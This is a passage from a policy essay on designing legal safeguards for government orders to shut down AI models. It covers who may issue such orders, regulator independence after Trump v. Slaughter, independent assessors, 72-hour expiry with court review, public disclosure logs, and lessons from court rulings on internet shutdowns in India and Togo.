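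Politicians have also shut down reactors too hastily. After the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, the German government announced that the country's oldest reactors would go offline for three months. The state of Hesse ordered the Biblis plant to stop without giving its owner, RWE, a hearing. A court ruled in 2013 that the order was unlawful, but by then the federal parliament had passed a law closing the plant permanently. A legislature may decide that a technology is too dangerous, but an official using an emergency power should have to show that the specific plant poses a danger.

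### Who could give the order

| Candidate | Likely speed | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet secretary | Hours | Voters know whom to blame | Serves a president who may have a quarrel with the company |
| Independent commission | Hours to days | Several people must agree | Members may be absent, divided or easy to replace |
| Technical regulator | Hours | Staff understand the evidence | Often relies on the industry for information and staff |
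| Court | Hours to days | Judges have secure posts and no stake in the contract | Can act only when somebody brings a case, and needs expert help |
| International body | Weeks or longer | No single government controls it | States can delay or ignore it |

An international body is a poor choice for giving urgent orders. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found in September 2005 that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement, but the UN Security Council did not impose sanctions until 15 months later. The agency's inspectors are still useful as assessors, because their findings are harder for a hostile government to dismiss than a rival's accusations.

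A cabinet secretary, by contrast, can act within the hour and answers to an elected president, but may run programmes that buy the company's products or may dislike its models' output. A court is the best protection against such motives, but it cannot look for incidents itself.

For most countries, a technical regulator is probably the best choice, as long as another body judges the evidence and a court can review the order. The regulator should not also be responsible for promoting the AI industry, as Commerce is. The Italian authority that restricted ChatGPT in 2023 is fairly close to this model, although it judged its own evidence. Parliament elects its four members for a single seven-year term, so a minister who dislikes a chatbot cannot simply tell them to restrict it.

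### What makes a body independent

Four features usually protect a regulator from the government of the day.

- Fixed terms, especially if they expire in different years, prevent a new government from replacing every member at once. A single term also removes the temptation to please whoever decides on reappointment.
- Removal only for cause means that a president or minister must show misconduct or neglect to dismiss a member. Without this, a fixed term is only a maximum.
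- A budget of its own stops a legislature or ministry from starving the body after an unwelcome decision. But the body's head has to collect the money. In 2025 the acting director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, whom President Trump had put in charge, declined to draw its next instalment of funding.
- Mixed appointment divides the choice of members among, for example, the government, the opposition and the courts. It helps only if those who appoint are independent of one another.

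The features work best together, because a president who can dismiss members may be able to control the body without cutting its budget or waiting for terms to expire. In 2025 Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and a member of the National Transportation Safety Board.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court made such a design much harder to build into the federal government. The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), whose five members serve seven-year terms. By law, the President could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025, Trump fired the commission's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged none of these faults and said their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

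In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court held six to three that the protection was unconstitutional. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one President, who must be able to remove anyone exercising it for him. The FTC makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues in federal court, all of which the majority considered executive functions. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners.

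Justice Sotomayor argued in dissent that the Constitution has no clause on removal, that the founders' views were less settled than the majority claimed, and that the ruling upsets more than a century of practice. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the President can now probably remove members of dozens of similar commissions without cause.

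An AI commission would very likely fall under the same rule. The majority wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties", and ordering a company to stop its model would do that. The opinion leaves room for an exception for the Federal Reserve because of its links to the early national banks, which a new AI body would lack. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court upheld the protections for the Federal Reserve's governors in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* describes that ruling more narrowly, as a finding that the administration had not let the governor argue her case.

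The ruling also creates a risk for drafters. In earlier cases of this kind, as the majority notes, the Court struck out the protection from removal and left the rest of the statute in force. If Congress gave a commission a strong shutdown power because its members were protected from removal, a court could strike out that protection and leave the President in control of the power. Congress could prevent this by writing into the statute that the power lapses if a court strikes down the protection. It should include this provision from the start because, as Justice Gorsuch pointed out, a president would probably veto any later attempt to take the power back.

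### What Congress can still build

**Voting rules.** Congress can still require a minimum number of members or a supermajority, according to the Congressional Research Service. Suppose a five-member commission may have at most three members from one party and needs four votes to stop a model. If the President fired both opposition members, the remaining three could not give an order. The law should require four votes rather than three-quarters of the sitting members, because the remaining three could meet a three-quarters threshold by themselves. The President could then gain control of the commission only by getting replacements through the Senate. But a president protecting a favoured company could fire the same two members to keep the commission from acting, and even a full commission might take too long to reach four votes.

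**Courts.** Federal judges keep their posts for life, and *Slaughter* does not change that. Congress could let officials ask a judge to order a stop but not order one themselves. This would protect a critic of the government much better than it would protect the public from a dangerous model run by the President's friends. The *Slaughter* majority treats the choice to sue as part of executive power, so Congress probably cannot give that choice to a federal official whom the President may not remove. Congress could also let state attorneys general and injured parties, such as a hospital under attack, ask for an order.

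**Bodies outside the executive.** The opinion distinguishes executive power from "investigative and informative" work that helps Congress legislate. Congress could therefore create an assessment office that reports to it, as the Government Accountability Office does. If that office could veto the President's orders, a court might decide that it was sharing in executive power. A safer rule would require a judge to have evidence from an independent assessor before approving a stop, because the judge would then make the binding decision.

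**States.** *Slaughter* concerns the President's powers, so a state can protect its own regulators as far as its constitution allows. Rubenstein's *The Myth of Inevitability* (2026) argues that states have an opening, and perhaps a moral duty, to protect their citizens if Congress does not act. But states might not go far. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills on frontier AI had failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice had become law. Congress could also override state laws. A governor can abuse a shutdown switch as easily as a president can, and the effects would reach far beyond the state if the company cannot separate its users by location.

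### Separating assessment from command

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes mandatory testing of the most capable models by a qualified third party. The tests would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse a release based on the results, but only because of these risks, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism. Amodei models the proposal on the FAA, although the third party would in some ways be closer to the NTSB.

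A framework that Anthropic (2026) released with the essay offers more precise options. An agency could act only if a developer had not completed the required reports, if the developer's evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could not rely on its own view of the danger. It would have to treat equally capable models alike and, under one option, ask a court for any remedy. In an imminent emergency it could act first, but its order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

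Under these rules, Commerce would have needed an independent evaluator to find a serious remaining risk in the dispute over Fable 5, and would have had to explain why other models with the same ability could stay available. The evaluator might still have agreed with Commerce, but others could then have examined the evaluator's report.

The plan has weaknesses, though. Anthropic presents the safeguards as options, so a legislature could adopt the blocking power and leave out the court. The agency could also reject an evaluator as unqualified and stop a company's next release without showing that any model was dangerous. Settling each evaluator's qualifications before the assessment begins would make that harder. Amodei would also allow a government agency to do the testing, and if that agency also gave the orders, the two roles would no longer be separate.

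Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse the company of seeking rules to lock in its dominance. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in restraining officials, because the Pentagon has already tried to blacklist it. These interests don't make the safeguards wrong, but they are reasons for someone other than Anthropic to draft the law.

California has started to build the assessment half. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) requires a state agency to set up by 2028 a system for designating "independent verification organizations" that can assess AI risks. These organisations must be independent of the companies they assess, but those companies may pay them at market rates if the payment does not depend on the result. The law does not require any company to hire a verification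 organisation, and these organisations cannot order anybody to stop a model.

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an earlier draft of the bill would have given private certifiers more influence. If a certified model hurt someone, the court would have presumed its developer had taken reasonable care, unless the victim proved otherwise. Legislators were right to drop this presumption, because it would have given developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

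Officials could still put pressure on the assessors. The agency must develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation that take into account conduct that "reasonably calls into question" an organisation's integrity, objectivity or competence. An official could use such a broad ground against an assessor who refused to find a danger. The pressure may grow in 2029, when a companion law bars unregistered auditors from doing the audits it covers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The state should have to prove misconduct to a judge before removing an assessor, and should not be able to remove one during an emergency.

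LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Newsom went further on 18 September, ordering new safety plans that revive parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. One proposal would place independent assessors inside AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026). They might have understood the significance of the agents' message board in May. But assessors who work beside a company's staff every day can come to share their outlook.

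### Capture, legitimacy and speed

AI companies can influence independent assessors because they control the models, much of the expertise and often the money. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face incident, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article republished by state senator Jerry McNerney's office. A company can withhold such help from assessors, though METR's use of the credits does not show that it went easy on OpenAI.

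Anthropic suggests in its framework that evaluators be paid from a common fund and assigned at random. Companies could easily afford this, since $400,000 is only 0.08% of annual revenue for a developer that brings in $500 million. Random assignment would prevent companies from choosing a lenient evaluator and officials from choosing a hostile one, but it would help little if every evaluator hoped to work for the same few companies later. A waiting period before evaluators could take such jobs would reduce the temptation to be lenient, but might also discourage good candidates.

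Another objection is that unelected experts should not decide whether millions of people may use a service. The majority in *Slaughter* argues similarly that when power is spread out, voters cannot tell whom to blame, and that a regulator insulated from the President may become more responsive to Congress. Separating the jobs answers much of this objection. Elected legislators write the trigger, an assessor reports whether the facts meet it, and a named official who answers to voters decides whether to act. The official may order a stop only if the assessor's findings permit it, and may still refuse to order one.

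Public opinion is another reason to keep whoever may give the order at some distance from elections. Klaassen and Frazier cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development to pause. When the public is this worried, an official could win votes by stopping a model on weak evidence.

Speed is the hardest of these problems. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, criticises a proposed federal framework under which a government centre must evaluate models before release. Developers could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline, so the check would depend on the centre having enough staff. An emergency rule needs a different default. If assessors have not answered within a few hours, the official could order only a short pause of the narrowest effective kind. An official who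 wanted a pause could still obstruct the assessors until the deadline passed, so the assessors should be able to report obstruction to a court.

Assessors would also have to prepare, for example by keeping a team on call, agreeing on secure access with each major developer and rehearsing with old incidents. The institute notes that with only about five frontier laboratories, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private industry. They would probably be more independent of the companies but less independent of the President. Using one public and one private assessor would reduce both risks, though the law would have to specify what happens when they disagree.

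### When a government ignores the courts

All these arrangements assume that officials obey rulings against them. In March 2016 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal struck down a law that would have hampered its own work. The government refused to publish the ruling, a step required for it to take formal effect, and over the following months filled the tribunal with friendlier judges. The tribunal kept most of its legal powers but no longer restrained the government.

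A government willing to do this could also ignore an assessor's report, or send police to a data centre without an order. Independent bodies cannot make the police leave, but they can delay the government and leave a public record that it broke the law, which may help company engineers, civil servants and voters decide whether to cooperate. If a legislature expects its courts to lose such a conflict, it should not rely on an independent regulator to make a shutdown power safe.

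## Time limits, court review and disclosure

An official who has an assessor's finding and enough keyholders' signatures may still be wrong. A judge can catch the mistake before or after the order takes effect. Requiring prior approval keeps a wrongful order from doing any harm, but a real danger continues while the judge reads the evidence. Later review lets the official act at once, but a wrongful shutdown lasts until the court rules. A compromise is to let the official issue a short-term order that lapses unless a court confirms it.

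Suppose one order in five is wrongful and judges always decide correctly. Each day, a dangerous system left running does damage *m* and a wrongful shutdown does damage *w*. The average damage per order then depends on when judges review it.

| Arrangement | Average cost per order |
|---|---|
| A judge approves the order first, which takes half a day | 0.8 × 0.5 × *m* = 0.4*m* |
| The order starts at once and a judge reviews it after three days | 0.2 × 3 × *w* = 0.6*w* |
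| The order starts at once and ends after 18 days without review | 0.2 × 18 × *w* = 3.6*w* |

An order reviewed after three days does a sixth as much harm as one that lasts 18 days, whatever the values of *m* and *w*. Prior approval is better still if the danger does less than 1.5 times as much damage per day as a wrongful shutdown, and the case for it grows stronger as the share of wrongful orders rises. A legislature could therefore require prior approval for the orders most likely to be abusive, which are those against named users or news organisations and any issued in the weeks before an election. But half a day is too long to wait for approval to shut down an agent that is breaking into hospitals.

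Another weakness of prior approval is that the judge usually hears only from the government, so nobody is there to point out that other models can do the same thing. A judge who reviews a short-term order after it takes effect can also hear from the company.

### The AI Kill Switch Act's timetable

The AI Kill Switch Act relies on review after an order is issued, and its timetable favours the government. According to the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider an order. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. Asking for reconsideration does not suspend the order, which has no expiry date. The company may petition the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of the order.

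If the June order against Anthropic had followed this timetable, reconsideration could have taken the first seven of its 18 days. A company that waited for the answer would have had 11 days left to get a ruling. The bill does not clearly require companies to wait, so a well-advised one would probably go to court on the first day, but judges would have no deadline to rule. Appeals courts can usually suspend an order while they review it, though the company would have to persuade them it was likely to win.

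A company that defied the order for all 18 days could be fined up to $360 million, at $20 million a day. The Secretary would set the fine after notice and a hearing, and would have to consider whether the company had acted in good faith. The fine might be much smaller, but no company could count on that when deciding whether to obey.

The bill's sponsors had a reason to keep orders in force during a challenge. If filing a petition suspended an order, companies would file one immediately, and a dangerous system would keep running until the court ruled.

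California's November recommendations cover emergency shutdowns and would also let the state cap the use of AI to design its own successors, Newsroom America reports. Such a cap needs an expiry date even more than a shutdown order does, because it isn't tied to a single emergency whose end would make it look out of date.

### A 72-hour order

An order can take effect immediately without staying in force until someone overturns it. The table compares the House bill with a rule under which every order lapses after 72 hours unless a judge confirms it.

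| Time since the order | AI Kill Switch Act | 72-hour rule |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Company must obey as soon as practicable | Same |
| 24 hours | Nothing is due | Official must give the court the evidence |
| 48 hours | Company's last chance to ask for reconsideration | Court hears both sides |
| 72 hours | Order continues | Order ends unless a judge has confirmed it |
| 7 days | Secretary's answer is due; silence means no | A confirmed order continues |
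| 17 days | Order continues | A confirmed order ends unless a judge renews it on current evidence |
| 60 days | Last day to go to the D.C. Circuit | Further renewal needs a vote of the legislature |

Delay helps the government under the House bill, but under the 72-hour rule it helps the company, which might file more documents than the judge can review before the order expires. The judge should therefore be able to extend the order once, by 48 hours, in a signed decision. The court would also need a judge on call. The June letter arrived late on a Friday afternoon, so a 72-hour order would have ended on Monday afternoon, after one working day.

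India already uses automatic expiry, though without a judge. Its *Telecommunications (Temporary Suspension of Services) Rules, 2024* let a less senior official suspend service when the home secretary cannot act in time, but the order expires unless the home secretary confirms it within 24 hours. This guards against a rash subordinate but not against a government whose senior officials want the shutdown.

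Such a government may also ignore the procedure. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examined 853 declarations of emergency and classed 115 of them, about 13%, as unlawful. Autocracies broke their constitutions more often than democracies did. Declarations were also more often unlawful where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them. This is a reason to prefer a few safeguards that work without the government's cooperation. It does not prove that second chambers do harm, because each added step is another one that a government can skip.

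The law should let the company restore service when the 72-hour order expires, without asking anyone, and should protect it from penalties for doing so. Where machines obey only signed orders, the expiry date in the order can end the measure automatically. The official should also need a judge's permission to issue a second order based on the same facts. Otherwise a ministry could issue a new order every three days, much as Manipur's government imposed short internet shutdowns one after another.

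### Emergencies that last longer

After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman (2004) designed a system for long emergencies. He expected democracies to survive such attacks but worried that frightened politicians would make temporary restrictions permanent. Under his plan, the executive could act alone for one week, or two if the legislature was not in session. A simple majority of the legislature could then extend the emergency for two or three months. Another two months would require 60% of the vote, the two after that 70%, and every later extension 80%.

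A governing party with 55 of 100 seats could win the first vote alone. It would need five opposition votes for the second, 15 for the third and 25 for each vote after that. Ackerman expected a president who foresaw those votes to use the powers more cautiously from the start. Under his proposal, the required majority would fall back only gradually after an emergency lapsed, so a government would gain nothing by letting its powers expire for a day and then seeking a new emergency.

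The plan needs changes before it could work for AI. Two months is a long time for a country to lose a service that its hospitals use, so the periods should be shorter. A rising threshold also helps companies with money to spend on lobbying. At the 80% stage, a developer needs only 21 allies among 100 legislators to end the shutdown of a dangerous model. A legislature could limit this problem by capping the threshold at 60% and requiring any lasting ban to pass as ordinary law, with a full hearing and no claim of emergency.

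Ackerman recognised another objection, that officials who have an elaborate emergency procedure will use it for middling crises. There is some evidence that easy procedures do harm. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, studied natural disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. Basic rights suffered more where governments could declare an emergency easily. More people also died where the constitution gave the executive more emergency powers, such as dissolving parliament or censoring the press. They had not expected this, and they think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. The study shows a correlation, and floods differ from rogue software in many ways, but it does not support the idea that broader emergency powers save more lives.

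The United Nations' *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985), a non-binding interpretation of the main international treaty on civil and political rights, set out a useful test for any shutdown order. The state bears the burden of justifying each restriction and must use no more restrictive means than its purpose requires. It may not restrict rights to shield officials from criticism. In an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, it may suspend some rights, but only as widely and for as long as is strictly necessary, and courts need not accept its judgement of what is necessary.

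The House bill fits this test badly because the company has to start the challenge, and an unanswered request counts against the company. Under the 72-hour rule, the government loses if it proves nothing, so the burden of proof is where the Siracusa Principles put it. The principles may be too strict in forbidding emergency measures based on a mere "apprehension of potential danger", since an AI system might do irreversible damage before its danger became clear. But that limit applies only when a state suspends rights. An ordinary public safety restriction can be justified under the easier test of necessity and proportionality, which is the better basis for a narrow order against one system.

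### What court rulings on internet shutdowns changed

Court rulings against internet shutdowns in India and West Africa show what later review achieves. Anuradha Bhasin, the editor of the *Kashmir Times*, challenged the shutdown that India imposed on Jammu and Kashmir in August 2019. She said it had stopped her newspaper's Srinagar edition for two months. In *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India*, decided on 10 January 2020, the Supreme Court of India (2020) held that the constitution protects free speech over the internet. The court required officials to publish every suspension order, although the rules at the time did not mention publication. It also barred indefinite suspensions and required a committee to review each suspension within seven working days of the previous review.

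The ruling did not restore anyone's internet access. The government had not shown the judges all its orders, and it argued that the danger continued. The court told officials to review their own orders and to consider restoring hospital services, limited online banking and government websites. *Jammu & Kashmir Internet Restrictions Cases* (Mukhopadhyay and Gupta, 2020) points out that 12.5 million people got no immediate relief. By May 2020 the Supreme Court of India (2020) was hearing a new case because mobile data was still limited to slow 2G connections. Fast mobile data returned only 13 months after the first ruling.

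The government gained time by failing to produce its own orders. A statute on AI shutdowns should provide that an order ends if the official does not give the court the order's text and the evidence for it by the deadline.

Compliance with the duty to publish has been poor. Human Rights Watch's *India Internet Shutdowns Hurt Vulnerable Communities* (2023) counted 127 shutdowns outside Jammu and Kashmir in the three years after the ruling, in 18 states, 11 of which did not publish their orders. Article 14's *3-Year-Old Supreme Court Order Restricting Internet Outages Is Ignored In India* found officials in six states ignoring the safeguards or getting round them on technicalities. These organisations campaign against shutdowns or report critically on them, but the Supreme Court has also criticised the secrecy. In January 2024 it told the government that review orders "are not meant to be put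 in the cupboard", according to Newslaundry's *SC tells govt to publish review panel's orders on J&K internet curbs* (2024). Yet Scroll's *Supreme Court dismisses plea seeking enforcement of guidelines on internet shutdowns* reports that in another case the court refused to enforce its own guidelines, although the applicants had named at least seven states that did not publish orders.

The 2024 rules wrote much of the ruling into law. SFLC.in's *Assessing Legality of Internet Shutdown Orders in India under the Telecom Act* examined orders from 2025 and 2026 and found that several states still cited the rules replaced in 2024. Officials in Assam suspended service "until further orders", despite the 15-day limit, and most states did not publish their orders. Officials lose nothing by keeping an order secret, because the new rules set no penalty for it and phone companies obey unpublished orders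 too.

Togo's government lost more clearly. It had shut down the internet during protests in September 2017, and seven organisations and a journalist sued it in the Court of Justice of ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc. The government argued that the protests could have led to civil war. In *Amnesty International Togo v. The Togolese Republic* (2020), the court accepted that national security can justify restrictions, but only under a law, and Togo had not pointed to one. The court ordered the government to prevent a recurrence and to pay each applicant 2 million CFA francs. The payments totalled about $27,000, or 1.5% of the $1.8 million that the applicants estimated the shutdown had cost Togo's economy.

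The ECOWAS Court's ruling against Togo came almost three years after the shutdown. On 26 June 2025, five years after the ruling, mobile networks in Togo began blocking WhatsApp, Facebook, Signal and Telegram as new protests broke out, according to Access Now's *#KeepItOn*. The government issued no official statement about the disruption, according to the Media Foundation for West Africa's *Togo internet disruptions amid post-protest repression*. In May 2025, the court also ruled against Senegal over shutdowns in June and July 2023, long after service had returned (Internet Society, *ECOWAS Court Finds Senegal in Violation of Freedom of Expression*, 2025).

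These rulings established that cutting off the internet interferes with free speech, gave India's reformers text that later became law, and gave critics a standard for judging each new order. But they did not end the shutdowns in question or stop later ones. The Togo ruling also left the government an easy way to justify future shutdowns, because the court objected to the lack of a law but refused to condemn a draft that the applicants said would let the government shut down the internet whenever it wished. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, by contrast, a judge suspended the measures within weeks, while the company still had business to protect.

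Both courts allowed a wider range of people to sue than the House bill does. The Indian court heard a case from a newspaper editor, and the West African court accepted campaign groups that needed the internet for their work. The bill provides only for the company to petition, and the company may prefer to negotiate quietly. A statute should also let affected users challenge an order. It should let the court finish the case after the order ends, so that an official cannot avoid a ruling by withdrawing the order the day before.

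### What officials should disclose

A user or a newspaper can challenge an order only if they know about it. But publication may help an attacker, for example by describing an unrepaired flaw. Ackerman observes that much security information quickly loses its value, which suggests delaying the release of sensitive facts until a date set in advance.

| Disclosure | Who makes it | When | What may wait |
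|---|---|---|---|
| The order: system, measure, legal ground, expiry date | The official | On taking effect | The target's name, for up to 72 hours, if a judge agrees |
| Reasons and evidence | The official | To the court within 24 hours; to the public within seven days | Details of a flaw, until its repair or for 90 days |
| Notice to users | The company | When access ends | Notice to a suspected attacker, for as long as a judge allows |
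| Report to the legislature | The official | Within seven days, and at each renewal | Nothing for the oversight committee |
| Final report | The oversight committee | Within a year of the order's end | Only what a judge finds still dangerous |

The House bill covers part of this by requiring notice to users and a report to Congress on the finding, the measures and the company. But the report has no deadline and need not be public. Under the bill, federal, state and tribal public records laws also do not apply to nonpublic information that companies submit. Companies need protection for trade secrets and descriptions of flaws, but the exemption has no end date, so a flaw that a developer repaired in 2026 could still be secret in 2046.

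India's experience shows that a duty to publish shutdown orders needs consequences. *Curtains over Connectivity* (Maheshwari and Daka, 2024) proposes a central database of shutdown and review orders. For AI, the public log that machines could check before obeying an order would serve the same purpose, and the law could deny an order legal force until it appears there. A company could then ignore a secret order without risking a fine, and an official in a hurry would have a strong reason to publish. If the log failed during an attack, the official could serve the order on paper and enter it in the log within a few hours. The log should keep entries after orders end and include requests that a judge or the keyholders refused.

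Someone outside the government also needs access to information withheld from the public. Ackerman would give opposition parties a majority on the oversight committees, with immediate access to every document. The governing party would choose the chair from three candidates proposed by the opposition. Opposition legislators have more reason to look for abuse than a committee controlled by the governing party would, and they would take the blame if they leaked something dangerous.

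Compensation gives officials another reason to be careful. If a wrongful order cut off a million customers who pay $20 a month, 18 days of lost service would be worth $12 million. The agency that gave the order should pay from its own budget, but only after a court has found the order unlawful. Officials should not be personally liable unless the court finds bad faith, because the fear of paying for an honest mistake might deter them from ordering a justified stop. Compensation repays people for their losses, but it deters carelessness better than deliberate abuse, because a government bent on abuse would gladly spend public money to silence its critics.

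### Warning signs in the records

Orders that each look reasonable alone may still form a pattern that does not. Journalists and legislators could look for such patterns if they had a complete log.

| Pattern | What it may mean | Innocent explanation to check |
|---|---|---|
| Officials stop one model and leave equally capable ones running | Punishment of its developer | Only that model had weak safeguards |
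| Officials renew an order on the same facts | An emergency power has become routine | The repair is taking longer than expected |
| Orders cluster around elections, protests or court cases | Suppression of speech | Attackers are active at the same times |
| Different orders contain identical reasons | Nobody examined the individual case | The incidents share one cause |
| Officials withdraw orders shortly before hearings | Avoidance of a ruling | The company fixed the problem |
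| Users lose access but the log has no entry | A secret order or an informal threat | An ordinary fault, or the company's own decision |

Timing is the easiest of these to test. Suppose that the weeks around elections and major protests make up 10% of the year, and that a government gives six orders. If their timing were random, the chance that four or more would fall in those weeks is

15 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9² + 6 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9 + 0.1⁶ ≈ 0.13%.

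A result like that would justify an inquiry, though real attacks on elections could also produce it. The researchers should choose the sensitive weeks before they look at the orders, because anyone who tries enough definitions of "sensitive" will eventually find a suspicious cluster.

Selective enforcement is harder to detect, because the log lists only the models that officials stopped. Investigators would also need the assessors' results for comparable models that stayed available. Detecting the last pattern in the table requires records from outside the government. Companies should publish a reason for every large loss of access, including those they chose to make, and users' reports can reveal any that a company leaves out.
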